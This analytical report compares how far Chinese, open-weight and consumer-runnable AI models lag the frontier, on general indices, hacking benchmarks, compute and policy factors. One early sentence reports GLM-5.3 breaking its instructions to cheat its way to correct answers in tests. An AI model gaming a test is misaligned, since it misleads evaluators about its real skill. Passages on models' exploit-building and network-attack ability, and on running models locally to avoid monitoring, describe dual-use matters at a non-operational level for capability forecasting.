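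Closed models first completed scenarios in this set in early 2026, and K3's weights came out in late July, so the lag for a first success was roughly four to seven months. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests by the same firm, the model broke its instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Testers have to check for this because a score obtained by cheating overstates a model's skill.

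Clark suggests a broader cause, which is that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. This fits the longer lag on held-out tests, but it is his impression rather than a measurement.

AISI is more cautious about why a model gets stuck. The steps of its simulated attack come in a fixed order, so a run ends at the first step the model cannot do. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a plan for that long. The number of completed steps would be the same either way.

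How quickly a follower might catch up depends on whether its model lacks a particular skill or is weak at planning. A developer could perhaps train the missing skill in a few weeks, or a human user could supply it. Weak planning would hold a model back on most long tasks and would probably take longer to fix.

The evidence on how well GLM-5.2 plans over long tasks is mixed. It matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks at every level of difficulty but failed to complete any of Irregular's scenarios, which suggests weak planning. However, it beat every other model on PostTrainBench, which requires sustained work, so it can apparently plan over long periods in coding. Z.ai may have trained the model heavily on long coding tasks and much less on long attacks, which would explain both results.

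### Repeated attempts

A lower success rate matters less to someone who can retry the task. The forum user louismegatron argues from older METR data that Chinese open-weight models can match the American leaders by running each task twice, and still cost less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and at that rate ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one completion, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models.

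AISI put the cost of one full-length run on the network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs.

But attempts are often not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds, and the user also has to recognise the successful attempt. In a real network, failed attempts may alert the defenders, which AISI's simulation does not penalise.

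### What a general index can show about hacking

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is why a single number like the ECI can describe them fairly well. A general index therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of a new model's hacking ability, and it is often available before the specialised test results. Among the recent followers, for example, K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on both the Intelligence Index and the hacking tests.

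The gap between a model's general lag and its lag in hacking is not a fixed number of months. K3 was 48 days behind on the Intelligence Index and at least three months behind on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Fable 5 in June. If those scores are comparable, its general lag was under three months, while CAISI and Epoch AI put its lag in hacking at four to seven months. For GLM-5.2, however, CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than overall.

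Epoch AI puts the general lag for early 2026 at four months and the hacking lag at six to seven, but the difference may come mostly from how the lags were measured. The four-month figure decides uncertain cases in the followers' favor. Without that allowance the general lag was six months, which is almost the same as the hacking lag if the hacking estimate uses a strict comparison.

An average can also hide a large weakness or strength in one area. If a follower matched the frontier in four of CAISI's five domains but trailed by 400 points in hacking, its overall score would be only about 80 points behind. The leader's odds of solving a hacking task would be ten times as good, but an 80-point gap corresponds to odds only about 1.6 times as good. The overall score would also hide unusually strong hacking skills in an otherwise average model, which is more worrying for misuse.

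General scores also rise gradually, while a specific dangerous ability can appear in a single release. K3 scored about 57 on the Intelligence Index and never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, released less than a month after K3's weights, scored only three points higher on the index but built complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. ExploitBench and Anthropic's test differ, so the jump in exploit-building ability may be smaller than it looks.

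The same caution applies to using the hacking lag as a guide to other dangers. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its results, which cover only hacking.

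## Which follower is being measured

The lag also depends on which models count as followers. Headlines tend to merge four comparisons: rival closed developers with each other, Chinese models with American ones, open-weight models with closed ones, and models that run on a home computer with the frontier. The ECI puts all of these models on one scale. In Epoch AI's scores, using data from 1 September 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 was 4.7 months behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. Google's highest-scoring model was 5.3 months behind, although most people would call Google a frontier developer. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, was almost 12 months behind.

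### Rival closed developers

The table below covers five models that led the ECI when they came out. It shows how many months passed before another developer released a model that scored at least as high. The last column shows how long it took for any developer to release an open-weight model that did so. The newest models in the data date from 13 August 2026.

| Leading model | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | Open-weight |
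|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | 0.5 | First | 6.0 | 3.3 | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | First | 3.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 0.8 | First | 2.6 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | First | 6.2 | 3.7 | Not yet | Not yet | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | First | Not yet | 1.5 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

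OpenAI passed both of Google's records within a month. Anthropic took six months to pass GPT-5 but only six weeks to pass GPT-5.5 Pro with Claude Fable 5, which became the overall leader. xAI and Meta have been about as far behind as the best open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark reached GPT-5's level one day after the open-weight GLM-5.1 did. In August 2026 Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than any listed model from Google, xAI or Meta, though its 0.2-point lead over Google was well within the margin of error.

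So a closed model is not necessarily close to the frontier, which only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have led since 2025.

Individual models do not lead for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Companies can lead for longer because they often overtake their own models. OpenAI was first from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and again from December 2025 to June 2026 with four more.

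These lags are sensitive to tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, just short of GPT-5's 150. If that counted as a tie, Anthropic's lag behind GPT-5 would fall from 6.0 months to 3.6. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after OpenAI's o3 and scored 0.15 points less. Counting that as a tie would cut xAI's lag behind o3 from ten months to less than three.

Which company counts as the follower also depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 16 days before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Epoch AI has no ECI score for Mythos Preview, but scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and estimates about 161, with a range of 158 to 166, compared with 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If a restricted release counts, Anthropic may have reached that level first, making OpenAI the follower.

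The leading companies were even closer in the autumn. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, eight days after Fable 5.1 came out. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score by late October. A fair estimate of the lag between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is anything from a week to about four months.

### Chinese and American models

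Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. Both ends of that range are consistent with measuring from the release of each American leader to the release of the first Chinese model at its level. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-mini.

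The September 2026 scores allow the same count for later models. Each model's date is the day it became available, whether or not its weights had been released.

| American leader | First Chinese model at its level | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
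| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

The average is 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's seven. It leaves out the levels that no Chinese model had yet reached, starting with GPT-5.4 Pro's from 5 March.

Counting back from Kimi K3 to GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score above it, gives a shorter lag of 4.4 months. Counting back to GPT-5.3 Codex, the last leader to score below it, gives 5.3 months, and scaling01 reports the two figures as a range. scaling01 used a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, but Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 is still between the scores of those two models, so the range holds. scaling01 also fitted trend lines through the leading models of each country and found them 6.1 months apart.

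The choice of index matters more than the choice of count. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind and the trend lines 2.9 months apart. scaling01 prefers the ECI because 58% of the Intelligence Index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. SPAR, an AI safety research programme, found a similar spread in March 2026, with its measurements of the gap between the two countries varying almost fivefold depending on the metric.

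SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent measurements of the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between Chinese and American developers. This is evidence that Chinese developers don't exaggerate their results more than American ones do, but they could still be training their models more heavily towards public tests.

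A reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag in mid-2026 is about six months, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's held-out tests. The newest evidence points to a shorter lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on the Progress Index when it launched in October, but that index tends to give shorter lags than the ECI. For example, Kimi K3 was 84 days behind at launch on the Progress Index and 133 days behind on the ECI.

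### Why "Chinese" and "open-weight" nearly coincide

Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model when Moonshot published its weights. The weights came out 11 days after the launch, so its lag as an open-weight model is only 11 days longer than its lag as a Chinese model.

The two groups overlapped less in 2024, when Meta published some of the best open-weight models. By the September 2026 scores, Llama 3.1 405B reached its level 58 days before any Chinese model did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several Chinese developers published weights after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model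 in April 2026. OpenAI and Google publish weights only for models smaller than their best.

The overlap therefore depends on business decisions, and it can fail in either direction. Some strong Chinese models are closed. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service, and it was the best Chinese model on the ECI from May 2026 until Kimi K3 launched in July. On the day Qwen3.7-Max came out, Chinese models were 5.2 months behind the frontier and open-weight models were 6.0 months behind. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. In July, however, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

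American open-weight models have mostly been further behind than Chinese ones since 2025. On the ECI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 7.6 months behind the closed frontier when it came out in August 2025, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14.1 months behind in June 2026. Amazon's Ergo was closer in December, at 175 days (5.7 months), but that figure is again from the Progress Index, not the ECI.

Raschka puts the Chinese and American open-weight leaders about three months apart. This is the time between the closed models that first reached their levels, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, rather than the time Amazon took to match a Chinese open-weight model. Raschka's figures imply that Amazon's Ergo scores higher than Kimi K3, because a closed model had reached Kimi K3's level by 23 April and none reached Ergo's until 9 June. A Chinese open-weight model must therefore have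 first passed Ergo's level between 27 July, when Kimi K3's weights came out, and 4 November, by which time Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it. That puts Ergo between one and about four months behind the Chinese open-weight models.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the hardware that runs it. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 17.5 gigabytes. That fits on a gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 gigabytes in the same format, or the memory of 44 such cards, not counting the extra memory a model uses while running.

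In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. It used GPQA Diamond, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the Intelligence Index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The small models performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The lag for small models can be calculated from Epoch AI's data in the same way as for larger ones. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 was the first frontier model at that level, with 75% in December 2024, so the lag was 7.3 months. The lag for the best small model on each other measure was 5.9 months for the Intelligence Index, 7.3 for MMLU-Pro and 7.8 for LMArena.

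Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps explain how small models catch up so quickly. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models and released them within days of R1. In Epoch AI's comparison, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5%. But the method works less well as models shrink. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA Diamond.

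Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The ECI, which draws on many more tests, gives a longer lag for newer models. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 145.0, a level that o3 had passed 11.9 months earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, scored 142.4 and was 15.5 months behind o1.

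The best available estimate of the lag for small models in 2026 is 12 to 15 months, based on two models. The lag may have grown, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 7.6 months behind on the same scale in August 2025. But that comparison is weak, because if gpt-oss-20b had scored a fifth of a point lower, it would have been matched with o1-mini and its lag would have been 10.7 months.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, is less optimistic about small models. He forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. Gemini 3 Pro reached GLM-5.2's level on the ECI in November 2025, so the forecast implies a lag of about two years.

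### Who can run which model

Someone who runs a model on their own gaming card avoids monitoring and bans, and buying the card attracts no attention. For a lone user who wants that privacy, the relevant lag is the 12 to 15 months for small models.

The best open-weight models are months ahead of that, but they need a rack of servers and people who can run them. A company, a government agency or a well-funded criminal group can manage this, so the lag that applies to them is the one for open-weight models of any size. For Moonshot's two most recent flagships, that lag is two to five months, depending on the index. The hardware needed has also been growing. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and the first open-weight model to exceed the 1.8 trillion parameters of the original GPT-4.

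A lone user can still use a trillion-parameter model by paying a company that hosts it. The host can monitor that use and refuse service, much as the developer of a closed model can, though a user may find a host that does neither. If the user rents bare servers instead, fewer people can see what the model is doing, but this costs more and takes some skill. The lag of 12 to 15 months therefore applies to private use at home, and a person willing to rely on a host or rent servers can use a much newer model.

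### The lag in training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Followers trail in compute as well as in capability, but the two lags can be very different. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴, less than half as many. DeepSeek's flagship was therefore more than 37 months behind in compute. But it scores 23 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, and its lag in capability was 8.5 months.

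The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. V4 Pro and GPT-5 make it possible to check whether this is enough to explain the difference. They have nearly the same ECI, and GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 6.8 times as many as V4 Pro. Over the 8.5 months between them, progress at sixfold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.6:

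6^(8.5/12) ≈ 3.6

That leaves a factor of nearly two unexplained. It could be an error, since Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. It could also come from training towards public benchmarks, or from advantages that only followers have.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* looks for such advantages. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The newsletter considers three ways in which companies with less compute might make up for it:

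- They could invent better methods. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute too, and the richer companies can pay more for researchers.
- They could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Leaders can copy followers as well, though, especially when the followers publish their models.
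- They could distil the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks this could cut the compute needed several times, but probably not tenfold.

Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours followers, and a severalfold saving would more than cover the missing factor of two. Distillation could therefore account for the numbers, but this does not show that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 or any other model.

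More training compute does not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, over seven times its estimate for GPT-5. By that measure, OpenAI was the follower that summer, although GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored three points higher.

Reasoning models make training compute an even less reliable guide, because they can also improve their answers by using more compute each time they run. According to a comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, training compute used to be a good stand-in for the cost of a capability, but reasoning models have weakened the connection. A follower might match a leader's score with much less training and then use more compute on every answer. scaling01 adds that access to chips determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast, so two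 countries with equally capable models could get very different amounts of work out of them.

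## Capabilities that followers have not yet matched

Almost every lag in the earlier sections ended when a follower reached a leader's score. Levels that no follower has reached have no end date, so most estimates leave them out. This tends to make the lag look too short, because the levels that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing from the count. Estimates that count from public release dates also miss models that laboratories have built but not released.

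### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the frontier reaches scores of 100, 110 and 130 in months 0, 6 and 8, and followers reach the same scores in months 4, 11 and 20.

| Score | Frontier reaches it | Followers reach it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| 110 | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| 130 | Month 8 | Month 20 | 12 months |

Someone who measures the lag in month 15 finds two completed waits and reports their average, 4.5 months. The wait for a score of 130 has already lasted 7 months, longer than either completed wait, but the average excludes it because it hasn't ended. It will end after 12 months, in month 20, and only then can anyone calculate the average of all three waits, which is 7 months.

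The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current score. If a follower reaches 110 in month 11 and the frontier reached it in month 6, the lag is 5 months. The forward-looking lag is the time followers take to match the frontier's current score. If the frontier reaches 130 in month 8 and followers reach it in month 20, the lag is 12 months. The two figures differ so much because the frontier went from 110 to 130 in two months, while followers needed nine.

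Almost all published lag figures are backward-looking, because anyone can calculate them from existing scores and dates, while a figure for today's frontier would be a forecast. The WeirdML team, for example, dates each lag to the open-weight model's release. This allows a fair comparison between the latest lags and older ones, but it leaves out lags that have not yet ended.

The time open-weight models need to reach today's closed level can also be shorter than their current lag. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. On those trends, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, which is 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they were at today's open-weight level 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months ago. Open-weight models double theirs every 3.9 months, so they would reach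 today's closed level in 0.8 × 3.9 ≈ 3.1 months. That forecast depends on the accuracy of the open-weight trend, and the newest open-weight model in METR's list of updates dates from November 2025.

### Using waits that have not ended

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that each of these patients survived at least until the end of the trial. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for using this partial information.

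The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes each length at which a wait ended, from shortest to longest, and calculates the share of waits still running that ended there. In month 15 of the example, the waits are 4 months, 5 months and at least 7 months. One of the three ended at 4 months, so two-thirds last longer than that. One of the remaining two ended at 5 months, which halves that share to one-third. The completed waits alone would suggest that no wait lasts longer than 5 months.

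This estimate doesn't show how long the longest waits go on. To get an average, one has to assume something about them. The simplest assumption is that a wait is equally likely to end in any given month, however long it has already lasted. The average is then the total time waited divided by the number of waits that ended:

(4 + 5 + 7) / 2 = 8 months

That is too high, but closer to the true average of 7 than 4.5 is.

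The same calculation works on real scores. Of the five ECI leaders in the previous section's first table, open-weight models had matched four, after 3.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 5.7 months, an average of 6.4 months. The fifth, GPT-5.5 Pro, had been unmatched for 4.3 months on 1 September 2026, the date of the data. Including those 4.3 months in the calculation raises the estimate to 7.5 months.

Five waits are too few for a precise answer, and they are not independent, since the release of Kimi K3's weights ended two of them on the same day. The calculation also assumes that unfinished waits are like the finished ones. But if a leader has made an unusually large jump, followers will probably take longer than average to match it, and data from earlier, smaller jumps can't show how much longer.

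### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview looked like a jump of this kind. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it on 7 April 2026, as part of a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. In early November, almost seven months later, commentators were saying that no open-weight model had matched it, though whether they were right depends on the test used.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

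Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence of a jump in it is weaker. The organisations in Anthropic's programme reported many more flaws after April, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Followers may therefore have had little to catch up on in finding flaws.

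These are the comparisons that bear most directly on whether an open-weight model has caught up:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Wait since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | About 161 (estimate) | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Unfinished on 1 September, after 4.8 months |
| ExploitBench | 57% | Kimi K3, 32% | Unfinished on 27 July, after 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's exploit test | 14% | GLM-5.3, 12% | About 4.7 months, if 12% counts as level |
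| AISI's new simulated networks | No published result | Kimi K3.1 Pro, level with Claude Mythos 5 | Probably 6.9 months at most |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. AISI tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. For example, it completed 36.7% of runs on a set of attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro would therefore probably have matched Mythos Preview on the new networks too.

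If so, an open-weight model capable of this kind of hacking was available by 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, but the evidence took another five weeks to appear. The commentators may already have been wrong when they wrote, with no way of knowing it. The same can happen with any recent model, which may have a capability that nobody has tested yet.

The evidence on exploit development conflicts. GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. This shows real skill but doesn't compare the model with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's top score on CyberGym is weak evidence because Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for its lead to show. ExploitBench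 still had room for higher scores in July, when the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most useful missing result would be an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro.

General capability is harder to judge because the only ECI figure for Mythos Preview is scaling01's converted estimate of 158 to 166. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about the model, the conversion is uncertain because Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks and few results link them to the public ones. Anthropic (2026) changed the report's wording a day after publication to make clear that its version was separate from the public index.

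Kimi K3 scored just below that range. K3.1 Pro probably scores close to 161, though this is a rough estimate. On the Progress Index, K3 matched a closed model from 23 April and K3.1 Pro matched one from 1 September, so K3.1 Pro added about 4.3 months of frontier progress. Epoch AI measures the frontier's pace at 14 ECI points a year, so 4.3 months would add 5 points and put K3.1 Pro at about 162. Because the range around 161 is so wide, the odds that K3.1 Pro has passed Mythos Preview are roughly even.

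If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated in June, closed models on the trend would have reached its hacking level in November 2026. Open-weight models, trailing by a further 4 to 7 months as UK AISI estimated in July, would have reached it between March and June 2027. K3.1 Pro seems to have reached it on the simulated networks at least four months earlier than this forecast. Mythos Preview's lead may have been smaller in network attacks than in exploit development, or followers may have sped up. The forecast was also imprecise, since the low end of Epoch AI's interval plus a 4-month lag gives early November 2026.

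On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, though a setup error had given the model some extra access at the start. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed that network. GPT-6 Astra was on public leaderboards by 9 September, so by early December followers had gone about three months without matching its result. That was too short a period to tell whether the lag was growing.

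### Models that laboratories hold back

All of these waits start when people outside the laboratory get access to a model, which the laboratory has usually already been using for some time.

Suppose a leader starts using a new model internally on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. A follower has an equally good model working on 1 April and publishes its weights on 1 May. The public lag is two months, but the follower's laboratory was three months behind the leader's, and four months passed between the leader's first use and the day anyone could download an equivalent. In general:

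lag between laboratories = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Part of Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview is known. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of notes on Anthropic's report, dates internal use of an early version to 24 February, 42 days before partners got access. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 8.3 months after that date, compared with 6.9 months after partners got access. But according to Epoch AI, the early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version partners received in April was much stronger. The 8.3-month figure is therefore fair only for the capabilities Anthropic had in February.

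Restricted releases can also distort public rankings. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was impossible because Anthropic had not released it publicly, although AISI has since published results for it. A ranking that omits Mythos 5 can understate the frontier and make followers look closer to it than they are. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic did release publicly, handed about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would have done better on those tasks, its score understates its ability and is easier for followers to match.

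Governments can also hold models back. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, about a month before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that officials were still debating how to release the two Anthropic models on 23 June.

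The US government has since set up a voluntary review of certain closed models before release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the review does not cover open-weight models so far. If a review delayed a closed model by a month, the lag measured between public releases would be a month shorter, even though the follower had worked no faster.

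In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. While the pause lasts, only other companies can raise the public frontier. A follower could match every model on a public leaderboard while Anthropic was using something much better in private. In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. That delay slows Anthropic's progress, so it could shorten the lag between laboratories' private models as well as the lag between released ones.

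OpenAI's mathematics model is an even clearer case of a hidden lead. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Outsiders can read the proofs, but they can't run the model on a benchmark. The public lag is measured from a model's release, and this model has no release date. If OpenAI released it in January and a follower matched it in April, the public lag would be three months, even though the follower would have matched it about six months after OpenAI posted the manuscripts.

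Followers also hold models back, but their disclosed delays are shorter. Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 within about two weeks of launch. Both companies presumably used their models internally before launch, but neither has said for how long. Without that information, outsiders cannot work out the true lag between the laboratories. The public lag understates the true lag only if leaders hold models back for longer than followers do, which is likely for Mythos Preview but unproven in general.

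### Access to chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

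Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot released a major model once a year instead of every six months, the average age of its latest model would rise from three months to six, adding three months to the average lag. Releases by other developers would fill some of the gaps, though the rule affects other Chinese companies too.

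Developers can release models more often by giving an existing model more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 this way, without pretraining a new model, and launched it only 99 days after K3. Moonshot says this took substantially more post-training compute than K3 had received, so the approach still depends on access to chips.

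Past experience gives some reason to doubt that a chip shortage determines the lag. The Interconnects essay *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead from mid-2025 to mid-2026, given how much more compute their developers had. But Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad throughout that year. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 15 days before the new rule took effect, so even the newest lag figures for Chinese models provide almost no evidence of its effects.

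### Limits on distillation

How much a ban on distillation would lengthen the lag depends on how much compute distillation saves. If it saves a factor of three, a follower that lost it and could not get more chips would have to wait for better methods to make up the difference. At Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold improvement each year, that would take:

12 × ln(3) / ln(6) ≈ 7.4 months

For a twofold saving, the extra wait would be 4.6 months. These estimates are high for a real ban, because followers would probably also buy or rent more chips, and some distillation would continue.

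Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cites an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects argues that new rules on distillation will not decide the balance between open-weight and closed models, because open-weight developers are technically strong in their own right.

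The best evidence on how much distillation matters would come from a leading model whose outputs followers could not easily collect. Mythos Preview comes close, since only selected partners had access. But by the time K3.1 Pro launched, followers could have collected outputs from several newer models on general sale, so K3.1 Pro's quick catch-up does not show that distillation is unimportant.

Interconnects points out that closed developers see how people use their coding and office agents on real jobs, and could train directly on that feedback. This advantage may be harder for followers to copy than a model's answers. It would matter most for work that benchmarks measure badly, so followers could fall behind there while their published lag stayed the same.

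### Money for open releases

Models are expensive to develop, and companies that give away the weights need investors or another business to pay for the work. Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would start having trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and that the effects would show in their models 3 to 9 months later. If the trouble began in December 2026, the effects would first appear in models released between March and September 2027. A lag measured in early 2027 could therefore still be short even though the funding trouble had already begun.

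Money is also coming into open-weight models. Mozilla notes that in the weeks before its September edition, a major American laboratory returned to open weights, and Washington considered banning open-weight models but decided against it. Amazon then released Ergo in December. Interconnects expects governments and companies that don't want to depend on a single supplier to find new ways to fund open-weight models, and argues that one country's ban would fail because developers elsewhere would publish similar models. New funders might not keep the lag short, though. Ergo was 175 days behind at release on the Progress Index, compared with 64 for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so if American companies replaced Moonshot as the main source of open-weight models, the lag would at first be longer.

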